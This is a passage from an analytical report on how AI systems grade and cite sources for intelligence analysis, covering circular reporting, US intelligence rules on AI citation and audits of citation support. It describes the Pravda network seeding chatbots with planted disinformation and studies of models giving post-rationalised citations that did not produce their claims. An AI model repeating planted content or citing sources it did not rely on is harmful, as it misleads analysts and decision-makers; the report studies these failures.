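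Under the Admiralty code, all of these invented sources should get an F. None had a track record, and a name like "Civil Registry" shows only what kind of body the source claims to be. The models used the type of source in place of a track record. People do this too, and it is often reasonable when nothing else is available. In intelligence work it can cause serious errors, because the source may be an institution of a hostile government.

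A table of credibility ratings that a model produces on request is weak evidence of how it weighs the same sources when answering a question. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers about which source was more credible with how the models resolved conflicts between sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference ran in the same direction as the behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it ran in the opposite direction. Khan's team also found that stated and observed preferences matched well for some models and poorly for others.

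Other researchers have compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of professional raters. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that read both images and text have built-in credibility ratings for news brands. It compares the models' ratings of eight outlets, mostly English-language, with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers. Because others dispute that site's ratings, the paper treats a match only as agreement with one professional standard. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) asked three models to label outlets reliable or unreliable, without defining reliability, and to give keywords explaining each label. With that design, a model can score well by remembering what others have written about an outlet, which it could not do for an unknown human source.

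The models in the Khan and Schuster studies are several generations behind the best current ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Making models larger seems unlikely to remove the preferences on its own, since Khan's team found stronger preferences in the larger models they tested.

### Circular reporting

The top credibility grade requires confirmation by other sources, so a grader can easily award it by mistake when several reports look independent but come from one origin. This is called *circular reporting*. The coverage of the Chinese ship is a mild case, since a system that counted outlets would wrongly count retellings of CNN's story as confirmation.

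A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a report of this kind is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each *independent* report then multiplies the odds by four:

odds after = odds before × 4ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of independent origins. With three origins, the odds become 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent. If all three reports repeat one person, *k* is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80 percent. An analyst who counted each report as an independent origin would put the chance of error at less than one in 60 when it is one in five. A retelling can add a little evidence if the outlet did its own checking, but seldom as much as a new witness.

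Language models seem prone to this mistake. Earlier studies cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models tend to favor whichever claim appears more often in the documents they receive. Schuster's team found that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse a model's usual preference for the more credible source. They also trained models to resist repetition, which reduced its effect by up to 79 percent and preserved at least 72 percent of the original preferences. The training does not identify which documents share an origin, however. Duplicates also defeat the source removal test, because withholding one copy leaves the others in place.

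Software can sometimes tell from the text that reports share an origin. Articles that credit CNN, reuse its quotations or repeat its particular errors probably come from CNN. Paraphrased copies that credit nobody are harder to catch. In secret reporting the text may contain no clue, as when two agencies unknowingly run the same informant under different codenames. Even a model that read both reports perfectly would count two sources, and only someone with access to both agencies' files could find the mistake.

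### Planted and AI-written sources

Repetition can also be deliberate. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33 percent of their answers, rebutted it in 48 percent and gave no substantive answer in the rest. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly.

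That figure needs some care because NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests to write up the false story, as well as neutral questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need ratings like its own. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later in 2025, tested four chatbots and found much less of the problem, with about 5 percent of answers repeating disinformation and 8 percent referring to Pravda sites. The references came mostly on obscure topics that reputable outlets had barely covered, and the researchers attributed them more to that lack of coverage than to successful manipulation of the models.

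Their explanation is somewhat worrying for intelligence work because analysts often ask about small ports, minor officials and obscure companies, which get little good coverage. A retrieval system may find only planted pages on such a subject, and those pages will agree with one another. By May 2025 NewsGuard had also counted more than 1,200 news sites that AI wrote with little human oversight. Most probably exist to earn advertising money, but they still appear in search results, and ten sites that rewrite one press release add no evidence to it.

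AI-written text also lacks some of the cues that once helped readers spot a poor source, such as clumsy translation or muddled structure. Language models may even favour such text. Schuster's team cites a 2024 study in which models resolving a conflict between documents tended to prefer the one written by a language model. The false report about the ship shows that AI-written text can enter official channels, where a retrieval system could later fetch it as a standard intelligence report.

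### Which parts of grading a model can do

Human reviewers' complaints about sources give a rough idea of what a grader can learn from a source's text. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists 77 comments, many in Icelandic, that reviewers made when they flagged web sources in a study of public information services. Some reviewers wanted the original source rather than a retelling. Others objected that a page was an opinion piece or cited nothing. A competent model can spot all of these problems by reading the page.

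Other complaints relied on outside knowledge. One reviewer knew that an author had admitted to using AI in his writing, and another pointed out that a referendum now had a confirmed date. A model could find such facts if they were public and it searched for them. Similar facts about secret sources are in restricted files, or only in the memory of the officer who handles the source.

Assigning the number in the Admiralty code is therefore a more promising task for a model than assigning the letter. To assign the number, a grader compares a claim with everything else known on the subject, and a model can read far more reports than an analyst has time to read. It can list the reports that agree, conflict or appear to share an origin. The analyst can check this list, which makes it more useful than a bare "2". The main risk is that the model's training affects the comparison. Schuster's team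 cites earlier work showing that models favour documents that match what they learned in training, so a model may rate a true report of a surprising event as less credible than it should.

The letter needs a record. Samet describes reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true, which is a matter of counting. If 18 of a source's 20 checked reports proved true, the raw rate is 90 percent. Three out of three gives 100 percent, which is plainly too generous on so little evidence. One standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

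estimated reliability = (true reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2)

The first source then scores 86 percent and the second 80 percent. Samet suggested in 1975 that an analyst or a computer system could keep such an index up to date, perhaps with separate figures for different kinds of information from the same source.

This arithmetic can be done without a language model, but somebody has to establish which reports were true, and for many intelligence reports nobody ever finds out. The reports that do get checked may also be the easy ones. A double agent can build a good record with accurate but harmless reports and then lie once when it matters, so the count can't replace a judgment about who controls the source and what that person wants. A model can help by searching the files for signs of trouble, such as a report that arrived too conveniently or an officer's doubts in an old message.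 A model working from the finished reports alone would have missed the doubts about Curveball.

When there is no record, the correct letter is F, but the models tested so far have tended not to give answers of that kind. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with "Can't be answered" as a third option. The models had no good basis for choosing between the two facts, but most still picked one most of the time. The largest model in the OLMo-2 family gave the third option an average probability of 0.2 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model in the Qwen family did best, at 59 percent, but fell to 46 percent once the invented sources had names. A system's builders can avoid this problem by having ordinary software fill in the letter from the agency's records, with F as the default.

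## Which sourcing rules already apply to AI systems?

Two published rules for US intelligence agencies cover AI and sourcing together. Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 sets out how analysts must cite an AI tool. Intelligence Community Directive 505 requires agencies to design AI systems so that staff can still follow Directives 203 and 206. ODNI issued both in the last two months of the Biden administration. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum on which Directive 505 bases its risk rules, but the directive still relies on it in several places.

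### How analysts must cite an AI tool

In Directive 206, ODNI allowed for new kinds of source by telling agencies to report any type that the usual endnote did not suit, so that officials could consider a separate standard for it. Standard 206-01 covers publicly available information, commercially available information such as satellite images, and the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from either.

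ODNI signed the current version on December 2, 2024, replacing a 2017 version that it had never made public, according to Federal News Network. The older version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, which writes guides for open-source investigators, and the 2024 revision was the first to require citations for AI. The standard covers both purely open-source assessments and those that mix public and secret material, MeriTalk reports. A finished assessment needs full citations with source descriptors, while a daily media summary only has to identify where each item came from.

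Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, lists four details that an AI citation must document. Mason, in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, reproduces the standard's example for generative AI, which also gives the prompt. Together with the details that every open-source citation needs, they make up this list:

| Detail | What the reader learns from it |
|---|---|
| Name of the tool or system | Which product gave the output |
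| Model version and relevant parameters | Which model, with which settings |
| Performance metrics | How often the tool was right in testing |
| Origin of the training data | What the model could have learned |
| Prompt, for generative AI | What the analyst asked |
| Source descriptor | What makes the output more or less credible |
| Title, date, link and classification | Where to find the output and who may read it |

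The metrics that Zubic gives as examples are precision and recall:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real cases

Suppose a vision model searches satellite images of a harbour that holds 120 ships. It flags 100 objects as ships, and 90 of them are. Its precision is 90 percent, because 90 of its 100 flags are correct, and its recall is 75 percent, because it found 90 of the 120 ships. Precision and recall suit tools that sort or count things. They are much less useful for a chatbot that estimates when a port will reopen, because nobody has a few hundred similar closures to test it on.

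In the standard's generative AI example, an analyst uses a platform called TalkXYZ to write a formal report on the history of Beijing, ending the prompt with "Include citations from National Geographic." A reader can tell from the citation for TalkXYZ's output that the analyst asked for National Geographic articles, but not whether the articles cited in the report exist, support its claims, or were available to the model. The citation would look the same if TalkXYZ had written the whole report without retrieving any articles.

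A fuller citation for the invented port example could read:

> HarborChat, version 4.1, response of March 3, 2026, unclassified. The prompt was "Using the 12 attached press articles, estimate when the port will reopen." The system ran with web search off and default settings. The vendor does not disclose where its training data came from. In our tests, the system summarised press articles accurately but sometimes gave outdated facts about port operators. We have no test results for its forecasts.

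This is a good citation under the standard. A second analyst could use it to ask the same version the same question, with the same 12 articles, and see whether the estimate held. This is possible only while the vendor still offers version 4.1 and the agency still has the articles. Until someone runs that check, readers of the citation cannot tell which of the 12 articles the estimate depended on.

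Pangea Research explains the standard's approach by comparing an AI tool to a human source. The tool's training data corresponds to the source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known faults to the source's limitations. The comparison works fairly well for a vision model that reports a ship in an image, but less well for a chatbot that answers from documents, because most of what the chatbot passes on is other people's information. The chatbot is closer to a news agency, and a reader who knows only the agency's name still doesn't know the original source.

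### Repackaged data

Standard 206-01 has a rule for a similar problem with commercial data. Many companies add to information that others produced and sell the result. For example, a platform might gather posts from several social networks, estimate where each author was, score the mood of each post and deliver everything as one feed. According to Pangea Research, when the provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted and what anyone changed or added.

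This rule helps analysts detect circular reporting. If two platforms resell the same posts, their provenance details will show a common origin, and a careful analyst will count the posts once. The rule also helps analysts separate what a witness wrote from what software inferred, since the text of a post may be genuine even if the platform placed its author in the wrong city.

A chatbot that condenses 12 articles into one estimate has repackaged data too, so it seems sensible to apply the same rule to it. An analyst who attached the articles can list them. But when the chatbot finds its own material, the analyst may see only the documents it cites, and can't list anything in the answer that came from the model's training. The rule works for a data platform because the company keeps each post as a separate record with its origin attached, but a language model's weights contain no such records.

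Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, described a broader aim in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. He said that analysts who use an AI system's inferences, judgments or scores should be able to cite them and "how they were determined with the right specs underneath them". But the specifications in an AI citation describe the tool in general and don't explain how it reached a particular judgment.

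### What Directive 505 requires of the system

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known as Directive 505, governs the AI that intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025. A later amendment removed the directive's roles for the agencies' diversity chief but did not change the sourcing clauses.

The main sourcing clause requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow the analytic standards, including Directives 203 and 206. Analysts still have to follow the standards themselves. The directive does not define "when relevant". The clause plainly covers a tool that drafts key judgments but not one that schedules repairs. It is less clear whether the clause covers a tool that summarises incoming reports for an analyst's own reading, even though a bad summary can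 lead to a bad judgment.

Another clause requires agencies to maintain data traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". It appears alongside a duty to carry forward the handling rules on data, such as limits on who may see a report, and the drafters were probably thinking mainly of those limits. If a system retrieved 12 intelligence reports and drafted a judgment from them, a log listing the reports would satisfy a reasonable reading of the clause. The log would help an investigator, but it would not show which reports changed the judgment.

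Directive 505 also has a classification rule that handles the same uncertainty differently. If an AI system could reveal or recreate secret data that it has been exposed to, agencies must normally classify its output at the highest level of all that data, with the tightest handling restrictions. In effect, officials who can't tell what an output drew on must assume that it drew on everything. That assumption is safe for protecting secrets but would be useless for sourcing, because an endnote listing every document a system had been exposed to would not help the reader.

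Directive 505 requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable for performance and for compliance with relevant guidance, and to audit them periodically. It lets each agency set the interval and does not list what auditors should test. An auditor could treat Directive 206 as relevant guidance and check a sample of AI-drafted endnotes, but Directive 505 does not require this. Directive 505 also requires agencies to track "AI provenance" and record their models in a central registry. This requirement concerns the model's history, such as who built it and which version is in use, not the origin of what it writes.

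### Accountability, notice and exemptions

Under Directive 505, intelligence staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with, and be able to review, challenge and reject its findings. But an analyst who can't see what a finding is based on can do little to challenge it except redo the work.

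Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, with exceptions for operational needs, security and the protection of sources and methods. The directive doesn't define substantial influence. Analysts presumably don't have to disclose that a chatbot tidied the prose of an assessment they drafted alone, but they might have to disclose that the central idea came from a chatbot, even if they wrote every word themselves.

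A watermark could have changed what happened in the Chinese ship episode. But Directive 505 applies to the intelligence community, and Special Operations Command is not part of it. The directive probably did not apply unless an intelligence agency supplied the chatbot.

Directive 505 also exempts some AI that intelligence staff do use:

- **Free public AI**, if staff use it lawfully on the same terms as everyone else and no agency has modified it. One clause, on risk management, still applies.
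- **Products under evaluation** for a possible purchase, as long as nobody uses them in operations.
- **A parent department's AI**, if it is not for intelligence purposes and does not run on intelligence networks.

An analyst who puts an unclassified question to a free chatbot is therefore using a system that no agency had to design to meet Directive 206. If the answer goes into an assessment, Standard 206-01 still requires a citation. The analyst would have to supply details of the system, though the agency knows no more about it than the public does.

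### What is in force in December 2026

The minimum risk practices, restrictions on AI use and impact assessments in Directive 505 came from President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and a companion framework. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the Biden memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption.

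The rescission of the Biden memorandum probably didn't cancel Directive 505 itself. ODNI based the directive on the National Security Act, an older executive order and a 2022 statute, and the clauses on sourcing, traceability, audits and notice don't refer to the memorandum. The risk management clause does refer to it, and is the only one of these clauses that also covers free public AI, so the rescission further weakened what was already the weakest part of the directive.

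The statute requires the director of national intelligence to keep up-to-date policies on how the agencies acquire, build and use AI, in line with the director's own rules on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. This gives some assurance that AI rules will continue to exist, but the statute leaves their content largely to the director, who could drop the reference to Directive 206 in a revision.

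These rules are likely to be revised. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived web page, lists Directives 203, 206 and 505 and Standard 206-01 under a notice that all such policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. ODNI no longer updates the page, so it is weak evidence of the policies' status in December 2026. In March 2026, ODNI was also writing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

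The Trump memorandum set deadlines for several replacements. By September 3, 2026, officials had to issue a new policy, with a classified annex, for governing AI in national security systems. The policy had to be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Agencies must then revise their own policies to conform to it. By October 3, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. Public information does not make clear how many of these deadlines the agencies met, and the annex will stay secret.

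The memorandum has no sourcing rule. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines a reliable system as one that performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A system that can't show what its answers are based on can still meet that definition if nobody required it to show this. Such a requirement could come through government contracts, since the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract terms.

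Other current documents cover related problems. The agencies' interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, became public in November 2024. It covers matters such as the agencies' authority to collect and retain information, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*. The Trump memorandum does not name this guidance, so it is unclear whether it counts as "associated guidance". In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's classification system, issued a notice on using AI with classified information. ISOO (2026) observes that adoption often moves faster than guidance. The Pentagon also had to update its directive on autonomous weapons by September 3, but it covers weapons that select and engage targets, not software that advises a commander.

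### Medical software in the United States

Under a 2016 US statute, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration explained how it applies the test in its 2022 guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026.

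In the 2022 guidance, the agency recommended that developers describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the software, the data it was built on and the results of any clinical validation. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unusual data. A program that recommends a blood thinner could display the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, along with the clinical guideline that applies. The doctor could then check whether the guideline leads to the same drug.

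That test concerns whether the doctor can check the recommendation, which is closer to support than to dependence. The program might have chosen the drug from statistical patterns and attached the guideline afterwards. This matters little if the doctor works through the guideline, because the doctor's reasoning then replaces the program's. An intelligence analyst is usually in a worse position, because there is no guideline for getting from an intercept and a manifest to a finding about a ship's cargo.

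The 2022 guidance also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because a doctor in an emergency has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Military staff often work under the same time pressure. Unlike the intelligence rules, the medical rule has a consequence for software that fails its test. The developer may still sell it but has to meet the requirements for a medical device, which can include evidence that it is safe and effective.

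### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence, which is close to grading sources. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, supply instructions that describe their accuracy and limits, and build in automatic logging of their operation. People who supervise these systems must be able to disregard the output and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

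For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires more specific logs, which must record the database searched and the input that produced a match. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring systems to trace an output to its source. It is feasible because a face match points to a single stored record, whereas a language model may draw on a dozen reports to write one judgment.

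None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A vendor that sells the same model to a police force and an intelligence service would have to meet the high-risk duties only for the police. Those duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

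### The missing test

None of these published rules requires anyone to test which sources an AI system's judgment depends on. Even if an analyst cites the system correctly under Standard 206-01, and the system logs its inputs and passes its audits under Directive 505, the analyst can still not know whether the judgment would change if one report turned out to be false.

Directive 505 arguably already implies such a test. Directive 206 requires an endnote where a judgment "depends on a source", and Directive 505 requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow Directive 206. An analyst can't honestly say what an AI-drafted judgment depends on without some way to find out, so the system should provide one. I find this reading logically persuasive, but I doubt ODNI intended it, because a requirement that demanding would normally come with a definition and a method, and neither directive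 has them.

An agency could more easily take the sourcing clause to mean that a system should link to the documents it retrieved. The analyst would check that the links work, perhaps check that the documents agree with the text, and turn the links into numbered endnotes. Readers would assume, as they do with a human author's endnotes, that the judgment depends on the sources listed. The testing methods due in October 2026 could have closed this gap without a new directive, but the memorandum left their content to the agencies and called for publication only "where appropriate".

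## Do the sources that AI systems cite support what they say?

The simplest way to check an AI system's citations is to open each cited document and compare it with the claim it is meant to support. Researchers have done this since 2023, at first with human readers and later mostly with language models. The cited documents usually exist, but they often support only part of the claim, or none of it.

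### Attribution to identified sources

Checkers first need a rule for when a source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one that most later work builds on. A system must supply a set of passages *P* with its statement *s*. The statement is *attributable* to those passages if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*."

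A checker can apply this test only to a statement that makes sense on its own. "It will reopen within 30 days" doesn't, because the reader needs to know which port "it" refers to and when the 30 days began. The checker therefore fills in the missing details from the conversation and assigns the statement a date.

A claim can be attributable to a source that doesn't state it, if readers can infer it from what the source says. If a passage says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, the claim that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the passage. Intelligence judgments often require longer chains of reasoning. For example, few readers would accept "according to the imagery, the port will reopen within 30 days".

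The rule doesn't cover whether the source is right, so a claim can be fully attributable to a forged document. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures, much as the Admiralty code has one grade for a source and another for its report.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into two automatic scores. Its benchmark, ALCE, takes 1,000 questions from each of three collections. A system retrieves 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages per sentence. An entailment model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then checks the citations.

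*Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose cited passages, read together, imply them. A sentence with no citations fails this test. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a sentence that passes the recall test. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't imply the sentence on its own and the sentence's other cited passages together do.

Here is an invented answer about the closed port, with four sentences and five citations to passages P1 to P4:

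| Sentence | Cites | Contents of the passages | Supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm closed the port on March 1. | P1, P2 | P1 gives the cause and date. P2 covers only crane repairs. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Crews have repaired the cranes and are clearing the channel. | P2, P3 | P2 covers the cranes, P3 the channel. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Insurers expect losses of $40 million. | P4 | P4 mentions insurers but gives no figure. | No | 0 of 1 |
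| The port will reopen within 30 days. | None | | No | None |

citation recall = 2 / 4 = 50 percent

citation precision = 3 / 5 = 60 percent

P2 fails in the first sentence because P1 supports that sentence without it. P2 counts in the second because P3 alone doesn't cover the cranes. The rule removes a passage only from the evidence that the checker reads. The model's own context stays the same, so the score measures whether the cited passages support the answer, not whether the model relied on them to write it.

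Recall also gives every sentence equal weight. A commander would care most about the forecast in the fourth sentence, which has no citation, but that sentence lowers the score no more than the one about insurers does. If the system left out the forecast, recall would rise to 67 percent.

The entailment model agreed with human labels 85.1 percent of the time on recall and 77.6 percent on precision. On questions that called for an explanation, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 had citations that did not fully support them.

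### Four kinds of citation failure

A low score can come from several faults, which need different fixes:

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A link to a port notice that nobody issued | Open the link or search a catalogue |
| The source does not contain the claim | A real notice that gives no reopening date | Compare the notice with the claim |
| The source is not the original | A newspaper's retelling of the notice | Trace the information back |
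| The claim has no citation | A reopening date with nothing behind it | List the claims and look for gaps |

Invented references are the best-known problem with AI citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses are fabricated. Deep research agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations.

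Error rates can be much higher when a model has to name scholarly works. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models supplied references for about 64,000 places in scientific text that called for citations, and researchers searched for each reference in Dimensions, a publications database. They matched 70.5 percent of the references from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 39.5 percent of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model. They then checked 100 unmatched titles from each model and classed 79 of GPT-5.1's and 97 of Haiku's as hallucinated. By that measure, roughly 23 percent of all GPT-5.1's references and 59 percent of Haiku's were wrong. Some of these were real works with inaccurate titles, which a reader might still find with some effort.

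None of the audits described here measured how often AI systems cite a retelling when they could have cited the original. Support checks can't detect this fault, because a retelling usually contains the claim. For example, a system could wrongly state that a special operations analyst discovered the error in the Chinese ship report, and cite The Jerusalem Post. The citation would pass because the newspaper printed the same mistake.

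Uncited claims are easy to count once a checker has a list of claims, but audits differ in how they score them. Some, such as ALCE, count an uncited claim as a failure. Others score only the citations a system gives, so a system that cites rarely and carefully can score well.

### Audits of citation support

In the first large audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people rate answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

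Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were on debated topics and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The researchers split each answer into statements and built two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations in the first grid that also appear in the second. These are the results for the research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, in percent:

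| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1 | 12.5 |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4 | 58.9 |

YouChat's results show why one score isn't enough. Most of its citations were accurate, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any source it listed. The figures are approximate because GPT-5 filled in the second grid, and its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ones on a sample of 100. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 percent in one place and 50.3 percent in another.

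Medical answers have similar problems. Wu and colleagues built an automated check called SourceCheckup in 2025 and ran it on seven models. Between 50 and 90 percent of the responses were not fully supported by their sources, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support. The rates are higher for whole responses because a single unsupported statement keeps a response from being fully supported. If a response contains five independent statements, each with a 70 percent chance of being supported, it has only a 17 percent chance of being fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

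News assistants did somewhat better in a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. About 45 percent of the answers they tested had a significant issue of some kind and 31 percent had sourcing problems, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). These are also rates per answer, so they can't be compared directly with rates per citation.

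### Results for newer models

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents for the consulting firm PwC. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But only 39 to 77 percent of the citations, depending on the model, passed a check that the page supported the facts cited to it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 76.8 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent.

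The fact check was strict. It failed a claim if the judge was uncertain, and it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, some of which the citation may not have been meant to cover. The sample seems smaller than the stated 130 questions, because every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth.

The researchers also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links kept working and stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Longer searches may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support. An analyst shouldn't assume that a system's sourcing gets better the longer it searches.

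*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set fourteen models a harder task. The models had to answer 222 clinical questions from four US medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. All of them received the same retrieved sections. Software confirmed that each quotation was genuine, and a language model judged whether the quotations alone supported the claim.

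Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. Nearly all the rest had partial support, as when a claim names a drug and a dose but the quotation includes only the drug. When researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1 percent, so the model had access to most of the missing evidence but did not quote it. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls this *citation failure*, where a good answer lacks complete evidence, and distinguishes it from *response failure*, where the answer itself is flawed and better citations cannot fix it.

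An agency should treat citation failure and response failure differently, because it can fix citation failure by having the system quote more, while response failure means the judgment may be wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes an earlier research system, STORM, with citation recall and precision of about 85 percent. Most of STORM's remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections the sources did not support between facts. The false report about the Chinese ship may have come from such a connection.

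It is hard to tell whether support has improved since 2023, because Liu and colleagues used human raters and ordinary search questions, while the later audits used AI judges and mostly harder tasks. Results also vary widely between methods. Under FACT, another evaluation framework, citation accuracy was 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search, well above most of the PwC results.

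Comparisons within one audit are safer, and they show no steady improvement from older to newer models. In the PwC tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points higher than the newer Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4. In the clinical tests, GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3 percent, ahead of several newer and larger models. Models have, however, improved at copying quotations exactly, and most now do so almost perfectly. AI companies have since released stronger models, to which these rates may not apply.

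Small differences between models mean little because the AI judges that check their citations are unreliable. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight AI judges on deliberately difficult citations, of which 18.4 percent had factual support. The judges scored between 0.649 and 0.750 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The differences between judges were within the margin of error.

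### Correct and faithful citations

Even a perfect judge of support would miss post-rationalised citations, where the source supports the claim but had no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document was also in the model's context and causally affected the statement. In the terms used here, a faithful citation has both support and dependence.

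A model that answers from memory can also cite the wrong document. If asked for the capital of Germany, it might answer Berlin but cite a page that is only about the city's nightlife. A support check would catch that error, but it would pass a citation to a page that names Berlin as the capital, even though the model didn't get its answer from that page.

Wallat and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone was not evidence for anything, so if the model cited the altered document for it, the model was probably matching words.

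When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if the document was a random one, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's summary describes up to 57 percent of citations as post-rationalised, but the experiment measured how often the model cited a document after text was planted in it, not the rate in normal use. A relevant document may also have contained real evidence that the model hadn't cited the first time. The results show that Command R+ often cites a document because of matching words, but they don't show how often its answers came from memory.

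### How post-rationalised citations arise

Systems that write an answer first and add citations afterwards produce post-rationalised citations by design. Gao and colleagues tested one in which ChatGPT answered without any documents and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On one set of factual questions, its answers scored 38.3 for accuracy, compared with 40.4 for answers written from retrieved passages, but its citation recall was only 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent. Low recall can therefore reveal post-rationalised citations when the matching program is crude, but a better program would find passages that agree with the answer.

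A model that reads the documents first can do something similar internally. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it answered simple factual questions. They ran each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next token, from one run into the other. After each swap they measured how strongly the model preferred starting a citation to ending the sentence:

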